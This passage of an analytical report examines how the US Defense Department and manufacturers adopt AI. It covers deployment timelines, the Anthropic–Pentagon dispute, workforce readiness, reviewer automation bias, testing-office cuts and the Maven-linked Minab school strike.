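Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* contrasts the 30 days with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in a Top Secret cloud. These figures measure different things, because the 18 months is how long Microsoft spent on the project, which must have begun before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. The model was in place by May 2024, less than 14 months after its release, but officials could not use it until the government accredited it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

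The department does not appear to have published how often it meets the 30-day target. The few public dates are discouraging:

| Model and network | Starting point | In place | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Top Secret cloud | Public release, March 2023 | May 2024, not yet accredited | Almost 14 months |
| Grok, GenAI.mil | Agreement, about December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | Almost 9 months |
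| ChatGPT, GenAI.mil | Work began, February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be on the portal in early July, but it arrived almost two months late. In May, Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, promised more models "within the next few months" in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and his timing was roughly right.

Neither Grok nor ChatGPT is a fair test of the target, though, because each was its supplier's first model on the portal and staff had to build and test a new environment for it. Replacing one version of Gemini with the next should be much quicker because the environment already exists. The best test would be the number of days between Google's release of each new model and its appearance on GenAI.mil, but those figures are not public.

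Validation may take longer than 30 days, even if the hosting and paperwork do not. Engineers might need 500 hours to judge 3,000 trial results by hand, which would occupy three people for the whole month. An AI office assistant would need only a much lighter check.

### The dispute over terms of use

A supplier's terms can keep a model from being deployed even when it works and the buyer can afford it. This happened to Anthropic's Claude when it was already in military use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* how US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

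In his January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon rejected these terms. Other suppliers were more accommodating, and OpenAI states that its models on GenAI.mil support all lawful uses. However, OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use models on that portal for combat.

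Both sides have a serious case. In a democracy, the legislature and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier's restrictions give a private company a say as well. The wording of those restrictions may also be unclear. If a drone chooses its own target after an officer approves the mission, the supplier and the armed forces could disagree about whether it is fully autonomous, and a commander in battle cannot wait for lawyers to settle it.

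A lawful use can still be unsafe if the model is not reliable enough for it, and the developer may know the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Surveillance law was also largely written before agencies could have software read everything they collected. A company may reasonably refuse to sell its product for such uses, as long as the customer remains free to buy another.

Around the end of February, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who said the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and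 found Grok much faster, but he offered no measurements and was defending the department's own decision.

Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of who made it. Changing suppliers for work already running on secure networks took most of the first half of the year and the summer. A department that can switch between several approved models is less exposed to a dispute, a price rise or a developer that falls behind, though it has to validate and authorise each model.

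Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position rather than acting on a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the order lets the department stop buying Claude but bars it from using the dispute to tell military contractors that they cannot do unrelated business with the company.

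On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. The judges upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

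The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, so the department could still exclude Claude. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

### How manufacturers and space contractors buy AI

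A private manufacturer needs no ATO to run AI on its own network. A manager can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon, though a cautious firm also reviews its security and has a lawyer read the vendor's terms. Putting AI on a production line takes longer because the firm usually has to justify the investment, hire a specialist to connect the system to its machines, and agree who pays if the system damages them. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, also has a say if the software could monitor staff.

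A company that makes parts for satellites or missiles is less free in how it uses AI, because it has to follow its customers' rules for handling their data. A US contractor that handles sensitive defence information generally has to meet a standard with 110 security requirements, and any cloud service it uses for that information must meet a federal standard. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into a public chatbot may break both the contract and export law. If the AI is part of a system the company delivers to the government, it also has to pass the government's security authorisation.

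The January strategy adds commercial risks. The department wants contractors to document their interfaces well enough for another firm to replace a component without the original contractor's help. Holland & Knight warns that this will increase pressure on companies to expose technical details they would rather protect. It also suggests that AI vendors may need separate products for the department, because allowing "any lawful use" conflicts with many commercial safety policies. A contractor that built its product around one model now has to consider that the government may exclude the model's developer.

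### Faster contracts in Britain

Britain has set similar deadlines for signing contracts. The *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 called for the Ministry of Defence to sign them within two years for major equipment, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. The American target runs from a model's release to its use, so it also includes hosting and security authorisation. A British office could meet its three-month deadline and still wait a long time before anyone could use the model.

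In 2023 the ministry also began to replace accreditation, its rough equivalent of the ATO, with an approach called Secure by Design. The leaders of each programme are now responsible for its security risk throughout its life, instead of seeking approval from a separate accreditor. This may suit AI models, since frequent updates would quickly make a one-off approval out of date. However, the people who judge the risk are also under pressure to deliver the system.

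## Workforce readiness and organisational change

An organisation that has bought and authorised an agent still needs people who can use it. Management researchers call this ability absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one study they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned another programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

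A firm's capacity to use outside ideas depends on more than its employees' individual abilities. Many firms rely on "gatekeepers", a few specialists who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warned that having gatekeepers may not be enough, because their colleagues need some background to understand the explanations. Gatekeepers are least effective when technology changes quickly and nobody knows which part of the firm could use a new idea. This roughly describes the situation with frontier agents. The capacity also builds gradually, so a firm that invests too little early may be unable to catch up later.

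The theory was about research and development, and agents might weaken it because a beginner can ask a chatbot to explain things in ordinary language. But beginners cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, and mission-critical work depends on people who can.

### Specifying, reviewing and redesigning

Organisations need people for three jobs. If a satellite operator wants an agent to diagnose battery faults, someone has to specify the task and judge the agent, which requires knowing enough about batteries to define a correct diagnosis and enough about models to design a fair trial. Engineers then have to review the diagnoses in daily use, which requires knowing a lot about batteries but much less about AI. Finally, a manager has to redesign the work by deciding, for example, who acts on a diagnosis at night and whether the old manual check continues.

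Hiring AI specialists helps mainly with specifying tasks for agents and judging their output. It does not increase the supply of domain experts, such as battery engineers, and AI specialists usually have no authority to change another department's procedures.

In a 2021 US Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants, 43% of managers named cost as a barrier to AI, 28% had difficulty identifying a use for it, and only 12% named a lack of AI expertise at the plant. The 12% figure may understate the skills problem, because managers need some knowledge of AI to recognise a use for it. Some of the 28% may have lacked that knowledge, while others may have been right that their plants had no good use for the AI of the time. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, and described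 organisational readiness as a key barrier.

### Vacant posts at the US Department of Defense

The Department of Defense's AI office, CDAO, has a division in charge of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, so a shortage of staff there could slow deployment as well as weaken oversight.

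A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of GAO's October audit, reports that CDAO was unlikely to fill the others while it restructured. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

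Coordination lapsed too. The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together staff from across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning from others' practices while it set up its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its role or how often it should meet, and GAO warns that it could stop meeting again.

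GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, about one AI use case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

| Question about the use case | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
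| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

All ten had taken at least one step towards governing their use case, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models.

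Ten cases cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted, and the survey may have reached the department at a low point, since it ran from June to August 2025, when the council had not met for months and GenAI.mil did not yet exist. The vacancies are less serious than they sound because the department leaves most of the implementation to its services and agencies, which have their own Responsible AI leads, but the survey answers came from those same services and agencies. The most worrying answers are from the three who did not know about monitoring, because an agent's test results may no longer hold after an update.

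The department may not know how many AI experts it has elsewhere. In December 2023, GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It had defined AI work roles but had not finished entering them in its personnel systems, so it could not properly assess its workforce or forecast what it would need. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for finishing this work, set a timeline and make its personnel plans consistent.

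In August 2024 the department promised to enter the roles by September 2026 and complete the remaining steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO considered two of the recommendations open and the third partly addressed. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO still listed its earlier recommendations on the AI workforce as open in May 2026, and that GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

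### When review limits the gain

The time people need to check an agent's work can limit what an organisation gains from it. Suppose an engineering job takes 8 hours to do and a colleague then spends 2 hours reviewing it, for a total of 10 hours. An agent takes over the job itself. The colleague still reviews every result and rejects one in five, and an engineer redoes those by hand. The average job then takes

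2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 human hours

which is a gain of 10/3.6, or about 2.8 times. If a colleague also reviews each redone job, the average rises to 4 hours and the gain falls to 2.5 times.

Organisations often check an agent's work more carefully than a colleague's. One safety-regulated company interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues required two people to review code. A second reviewer adds 2 hours to every job and reduces the gain to 1.8 times. The table leaves out any review of the redone jobs:

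| Arrangement | Human hours per job | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| People do the job, one reviewer | 10 | none |
| Agent, one reviewer, one in five redone | 3.6 | 2.8 times |
| Agent, two reviewers, one in five redone | 5.6 | 1.8 times |
| Agent that never fails, one reviewer | 2 | 5 times |
| Agent that never fails, two reviewers | 4 | 2.5 times |

Even a perfect agent saves less time with two reviewers than the flawed agent does with one. A better model therefore helps much more if the organisation also becomes confident enough to review less, which requires evidence from validation.

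The gain can disappear if few people are qualified to review. Suppose ten engineers each work 40 hours a week. Eight of them finish 40 jobs a week, and the two most senior spend all 80 of their hours reviewing those jobs. With the agent, the eight have only 64 hours of work to redo between them, but the team's output stays the same because the seniors can still review only 40 jobs a week. Output cannot increase until some of the eight qualify as reviewers.

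### Over-trust and loss of skill

These calculations assume that reviewers catch every bad result. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists had the right training, and the scans contained the evidence they needed.

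Better AI can make people check its work less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. Boredom probably adds to this in long-running work. An engineer who reviews four jobs a day from an agent that fails once in 200 jobs will see a mistake only about once every ten weeks.

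An organisation can measure over-trust by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does the same by projecting fake images of weapons onto baggage scans. The method takes reviewers some time, and someone has to make sure that the planted errors never reach the real machine. But without this test, a manager who sees only a signed form cannot tell whether the reviewer checked the output carefully or approved it automatically.

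Reviewers may also lose the skills they need for reviewing. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After they had started using it, they found one in only 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The comparison was not randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

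Beginners who use AI may never acquire the skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

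None of these studies took place in a spacecraft control room or a factory, but the risk there may be greater. Today's reviewers learned by doing the routine work that agents would take over. If a satellite operator gives agents all its routine diagnoses, it may have nobody in ten years who can check the difficult ones. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots, so they have pilots practise flying by hand. An operator could likewise reserve some routine diagnoses for people, but this would reduce the savings, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may see it as waste.

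### What factories did with electricity

Even with plenty of good reviewers, an organisation may gain little by adding an agent to an old procedure. Economists often illustrate this with factory electrification. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to pass 50%, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990).

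A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep the shafts short. Many of the first factories to electrify kept this layout and used electric motors to turn the old shafts, an arrangement called group drive. Group drive changed little about how people worked. The old engines and belts often stayed in place unused, so the factory had more equipment for about the same output.

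The large savings came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them. They could also shut down one section for repairs while the others kept running. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the higher output from the same capital and labour more important than the energy saved.

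Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their steam plants still worked, unit drive usually required a new building, and architects and engineers had to learn to design such buildings site by site. Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s. David links roughly half of that rise to the spread of electric motors.

Using an agent to draft a report that still goes through the same five approvals resembles group drive. The draft is ready sooner but then waits for the first approver. The equivalent of unit drive would be to identify which approvals existed only because drafting was slow and expensive.

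David's example was a technology that succeeded, but productivity also stays flat when a firm adopts a useless one. Slow gains from AI are therefore no evidence that larger ones will follow. David also pointed out that information systems don't wear out as buildings do. Factory owners eventually had to rebuild and could redesign then, but an office can keep an outdated procedure indefinitely, even though changing it should cost less than replacing a building.

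### The productivity J-curve

In what economists call a "productivity J-curve", a new technology first lowers productivity and later raises it above its old level. Part of the early drop can be an accounting effect, because time spent redesigning work counts as a cost long before it raises output. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and three co-authors found signs of real disruption as well. They combined the 2021 survey of plant managers with data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The AI they studied included machine vision and AI-enabled robots, and the data predate the spread of generative AI.

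The early loss in productivity was estimated in three ways. Each figure is the drop associated with one standard deviation more AI use, roughly the difference between an average plant and one that uses AI fairly heavily.

| Comparison | Loss of productivity |
|---|---|
| Between plants in 2021, allowing for size, capital, management and other technology | 1.3% |
| Within the same firms, 2012 to 2017 | About 2% |
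| Plants that adopted AI only because their managers saw no lack of AI skills | About 44% |

The 44% estimate applies to marginal adopters, which made up about 3% of the sample and had digitised less than the average plant, so it is not a forecast for a typical plant. It also depends on the assumption that a manager's answer about AI skills is related to productivity only through AI use. Plants without a skills gap used only slightly more AI than the others, so the method scales up a small difference in productivity, including any part unrelated to AI use. The two smaller estimates are a better guide for most firms, although they may be too low because surveys measure AI use imprecisely.

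Firms that were using AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, over a period when total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. The comparison excludes firms that closed, so it probably overstates the benefits of AI. The data also do not record when each firm adopted AI, so they cannot be used to measure how long the loss lasts.

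Other changes at the plants may explain why productivity fell. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Losses were smaller in plants that run continuously and make few products, where a model has more repetition to learn from. Losses were larger in plants at least 25 years old, and McElheran and colleagues traced about half of the loss there to the abandonment of certain management practices. Ordinary workers became less likely to take part in reviews of production figures or to know the production targets. Those practices had helped managers learn what workers knew about the machines.

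That estimate relies on the same method as the 44%, so its size is uncertain. But it suggests a simple precaution, which is to keep asking production-line workers what they see, even after a model starts making the predictions. Space agencies and armed forces also depend on long experience that nobody has written down, and they could lose it in the same way.

### Four remedies

Training is the obvious remedy and can start at once, but few GenAI.mil users had signed up for it by June 2026. CSIS proposes that colleges set up "AI Adoption Accelerators" to teach young people to plan and install AI projects, and to place these students with local firms through coursework, internships or jobs. In return, the government would reimburse participating colleges for more of their research overheads. Graduates could help a small manufacturer that has nobody to run trials. However, they would arrive without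 knowing the machines, so they could support the firm's experienced staff but not review an agent's work in their place.

AI developers also place their own engineers with customers. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, popularised these "forward-deployed engineers", and OpenAI and Anthropic have built similar teams. The engineers know the models' weaknesses and can adapt the software on site. Customers who can afford them probably get a working system much sooner.

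The drawback, which follows from Cohen and Levinthal's point about gatekeepers, is that much of the knowledge leaves with the engineers if the customer's staff learn little during the project. The customer then needs the engineers again for the next model. The engineers also work for the company whose product they are helping to assess. A customer can reduce both problems by pairing each engineer with an employee, requiring the developer to hand over the tests and documentation, and having its own people decide whether the agent passes. Most small manufacturers could not afford these engineers, and engineers without security clearances cannot do this work on secret networks.

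The GenAI.mil task force does something similar with the US military's own people. Collins reports that two captains lead it, one from the Army and one from the Air Force, and that it places technical experts in operational units. The experts' knowledge stays inside the department, and a commander in the unit can change a procedure immediately. But if one team could reorganise a unit of 500 people in a month, 20 teams would need 25 years to cover three million people. The approach can work across the department only if units copy one another's solutions, and sharing them requires the kind of coordination that lapsed when the Responsible AI council stopped meeting.

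Agents can also help install other agents. They can write the code that connects a model to an old database, convert scanned manuals into searchable text, draft test cases and compare a written procedure with logs of what staff actually do. This would reduce the cost that many plant managers named as a barrier. It may also ease the shortage of reviewers. If an agent prepared evidence that cut the review in the earlier example from 2 hours to 1, the gain would rise from 2.8 times to 3.8 times, a slightly larger improvement than halving the share of rejected jobs would bring.

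Agents are less useful for deciding what counts as an acceptable result. METR's staff scored several AI-designed evaluations and judged none of them useful. An agent that installs software also needs broad access to the systems it connects, which security officials have good reason to refuse. Engineers also learn a lot about an agent by installing it themselves. If a firm delegates the whole installation, it may have a working agent within a week but nobody who understands it well enough to notice when it starts to go wrong.

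## When slow adoption protects and when it only delays

Testing, authorising and staffing an agent properly can take months or years. Some of that time prevents accidents and some of it is wasted. A check is a safeguard if it prevents more expected harm than its delay causes, and any other delay is friction.

### The value of one more check

Suppose an agent has written new driving software for a rover that cost $2.7 billion, roughly the price of Perseverance. A further round of tests would cost $50 million in delay and remove a 2% chance of losing the rover. The expected saving is

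0.02 × $2.7 billion = $54 million

so the tests are a safeguard, though only by $4 million. If they remove a 1% chance of loss, they save $27 million and are friction. The verdict changes at about 1.85%.

Hardly anyone could tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk in advance. NASA has landed five rovers on Mars without losing one, but that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% per landing. Expert judgment can be even less precise. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

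A check is also worth less when earlier checks have already removed some of the risk. If the software has a 4% chance of a fatal fault and each round of testing halves that chance, the first round removes two percentage points of risk and is worth $54 million. An identical second round removes one point and is worth $27 million. Another round may therefore not justify the delay, even though the previous one did.

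### A leak that cost NASA two years

NASA faced a decision like this in December 2015. Its InSight lander was due to leave for Mars the following March, carrying a French seismometer so sensitive that its sensors had to sit in a vacuum. Engineers had already repaired one leak in the vacuum container, but a late test in extreme cold found that it still leaked, and NASA called off the launch. Earth and Mars are well placed for a launch only about every 26 months, so InSight did not leave until May 2018. The delay added about $154 million to the mission's $675 million budget. The repaired instrument later recorded more than 1,300 marsquakes.

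Waiting was worthwhile if the leak had more than a 23% chance of wasting the whole $675 million. The chance was probably much higher, because the seismometer was the main reason for the mission.

The cold test itself took little time, and nearly all the delay came from the fault it found. A check like this can be worth keeping even if it rarely finds anything. An approval queue, by contrast, delays every project, including those with nothing wrong.

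InSight is a favourable example, since tests that find nothing seldom become well known. Its fault was also a leak in conventional hardware, which engineers could measure, whereas an agent's fault may appear in only one run out of hundreds.

### Arguments for speed and for caution

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops may be safer with a new weapon that has some faults than with an older and worse one. If a drone detection system would save two soldiers a month, six more months of testing would mean twelve more deaths. Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious, because approving a system that fails is more likely to end a career than delaying a good one.

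Defenders of speed add that rivals will not wait. Kane and Chaudhry accept that armed forces compete over AI, but argue that the advantage goes to the force that integrates a technology most broadly, which may not be the first to field it. Broad integration requires trained people and test facilities as well as fast approvals. Speed in battle may not bring victory either. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein says leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success.

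Another argument for faster adoption is that the old rules suit other technology. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's haste but still call the removal of many barriers long overdue, because a single test before deployment makes little sense for a model that changes constantly. This is a reason to rewrite the rules, as GAO has proposed for weapons testing, rather than drop them.

The first reason for caution is that checks are hard to restore once removed. A secretary can abolish a testing post with one signature, but restoring it may require finding someone with a security clearance and years of experience. Failures can also take years to appear, and by then many units may depend on the faulty system. A flaw in an AI model reaches every user of that model at once.

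Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried evaluation can slow adoption, because operators stop using a tool when nobody can tell them where it fails. In their view, the Pentagon has relaxed its rules without building the capacity to evaluate what it buys. In May 2026 it raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but gave no office responsibility for it and no money to fund it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations from its leading AI projects, so faster approvals had not yet produced the promised results.

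Caution can go too far. A later failure is always possible, and that possibility alone could justify keeping every check forever. Whether to keep a particular check has to depend on what it finds and how much expense and delay it adds.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The office independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions before troops depend on them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that the office's redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the deployment of the best systems.

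The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Of the 126 posts, 106 had been filled, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, but unevenly. GAO lists 10 posts for cyber assessment before the cuts and 9 in January, while land warfare went from 19 to 5.

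The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they finished testing, merged or were cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole fall. The office removed others after deciding that they no longer needed oversight. Despite the shorter list, the workload rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to almost six in June 2025, and was still almost four in January.

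GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The gap is widest for the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. Defense News reports that, as of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid legally required tests.

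Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year. That is more than $3 million for each post cut, so most of the savings must come from elsewhere, such as contractors. Two years of savings would still be less than the price of one B-21 bomber. If the lost oversight would have prevented a fault costing as much as a B-21 every two years, the cuts lose money, even without counting casualties. Faster delivery could add to the benefits, but neither the memo nor GAO put a value on it.

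GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. This is weak evidence that the cuts are harmless, because a year is too short for many such faults to appear. The people who described the risk work in the office that lost the posts. There is good evidence that the office has less capacity, but it is not known whether the lost capacity was a safeguard or only caused delay.

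The department could have made this easier to find out by keeping full oversight for a random half of the programmes and comparing the faults that later appeared in each group. Comparing the 15 middle-tier efforts under oversight with the other 95 will be much less informative, since the office may have picked the riskiest ones to oversee.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, and a UN fact-finding mission reported the same numbers. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found that an American strike had hit the school and that there were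 reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

ProPublica reports that President Trump first blamed Iran without giving evidence. Open-source investigators at Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Airwars reports that, as of June, the US government had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there.

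Reports largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. American records still described the site as a military facility. An analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the relevant systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

Accounts differ on what AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that a fixed site like this one would probably have come from a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers should also have looked at the site in the day or two before the strike.

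In Bloomberg's later account, the Maven Smart System played a larger part. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the site was among those Maven recommended attacking on the first day. They said some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

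These accounts are partly compatible, because people could have put the school on a list years earlier and Maven could then have passed the old error into the first day's plan. Bloomberg's version deserves more weight because its sources worked on the review, but they are anonymous and nobody outside can check them. It is also unclear whether reviewers working at the older pace would have noticed the error. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes too far, since the article also lists old intelligence and cuts in staff who worked to prevent civilian harm.

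Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven at the time, but the part it played is unknown. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but he believed the military had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) rightly objects that Anthropic cannot know this if it does not know how the model was used. The principle is also a weak protection if the person has only moments to decide. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or a day's work for 63 people.

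Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The head of Palantir's British business has said that armed forces decide how to use such tools, according to MyJoyOnline. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The replacement would not by itself prevent another Minab, because any model can produce errors from an outdated record.

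The official inquiry has not settled these disputes. Egypt Independent reports that the Pentagon gave it to an officer from outside Central Command. According to members of Congress cited in that report, the officer submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held. Amnesty International USA notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November.

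A review by specialists in preventing civilian harm looks like a safeguard, but according to Bloomberg they did not assess the site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts. Air Force Times reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had shrunk by about 90%, and that a team assessing casualties had gone from ten people to one. The site was fixed and had been on record for years, so specialists could have checked it before the war. That would have meant paying their salaries, but it would have taken no time during the fighting. Nobody can be sure they would have caught the error, but satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school.

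AI could have helped with the same check. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster, and software can do either for thousands of sites. According to Bloomberg, the military used AI to propose targets faster while it had fewer people to check them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, made a similar point in June: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

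### Moving quickly only where errors are cheap

An obvious compromise is to adopt AI quickly where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and slowly everywhere else. An office could let staff draft travel requests with a new model on the day it arrives, but spend a year testing an agent that sends commands to a satellite. Scarce testers can then work where they prevent the most harm, and people learn the model's weaknesses on low-risk work.

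Cheap errors can still add up. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million heaviest users made one uncorrected $20 mistake a week, the total would be about $520 million a year. A central team should therefore look for patterns of small errors, even if no single error would justify a review.

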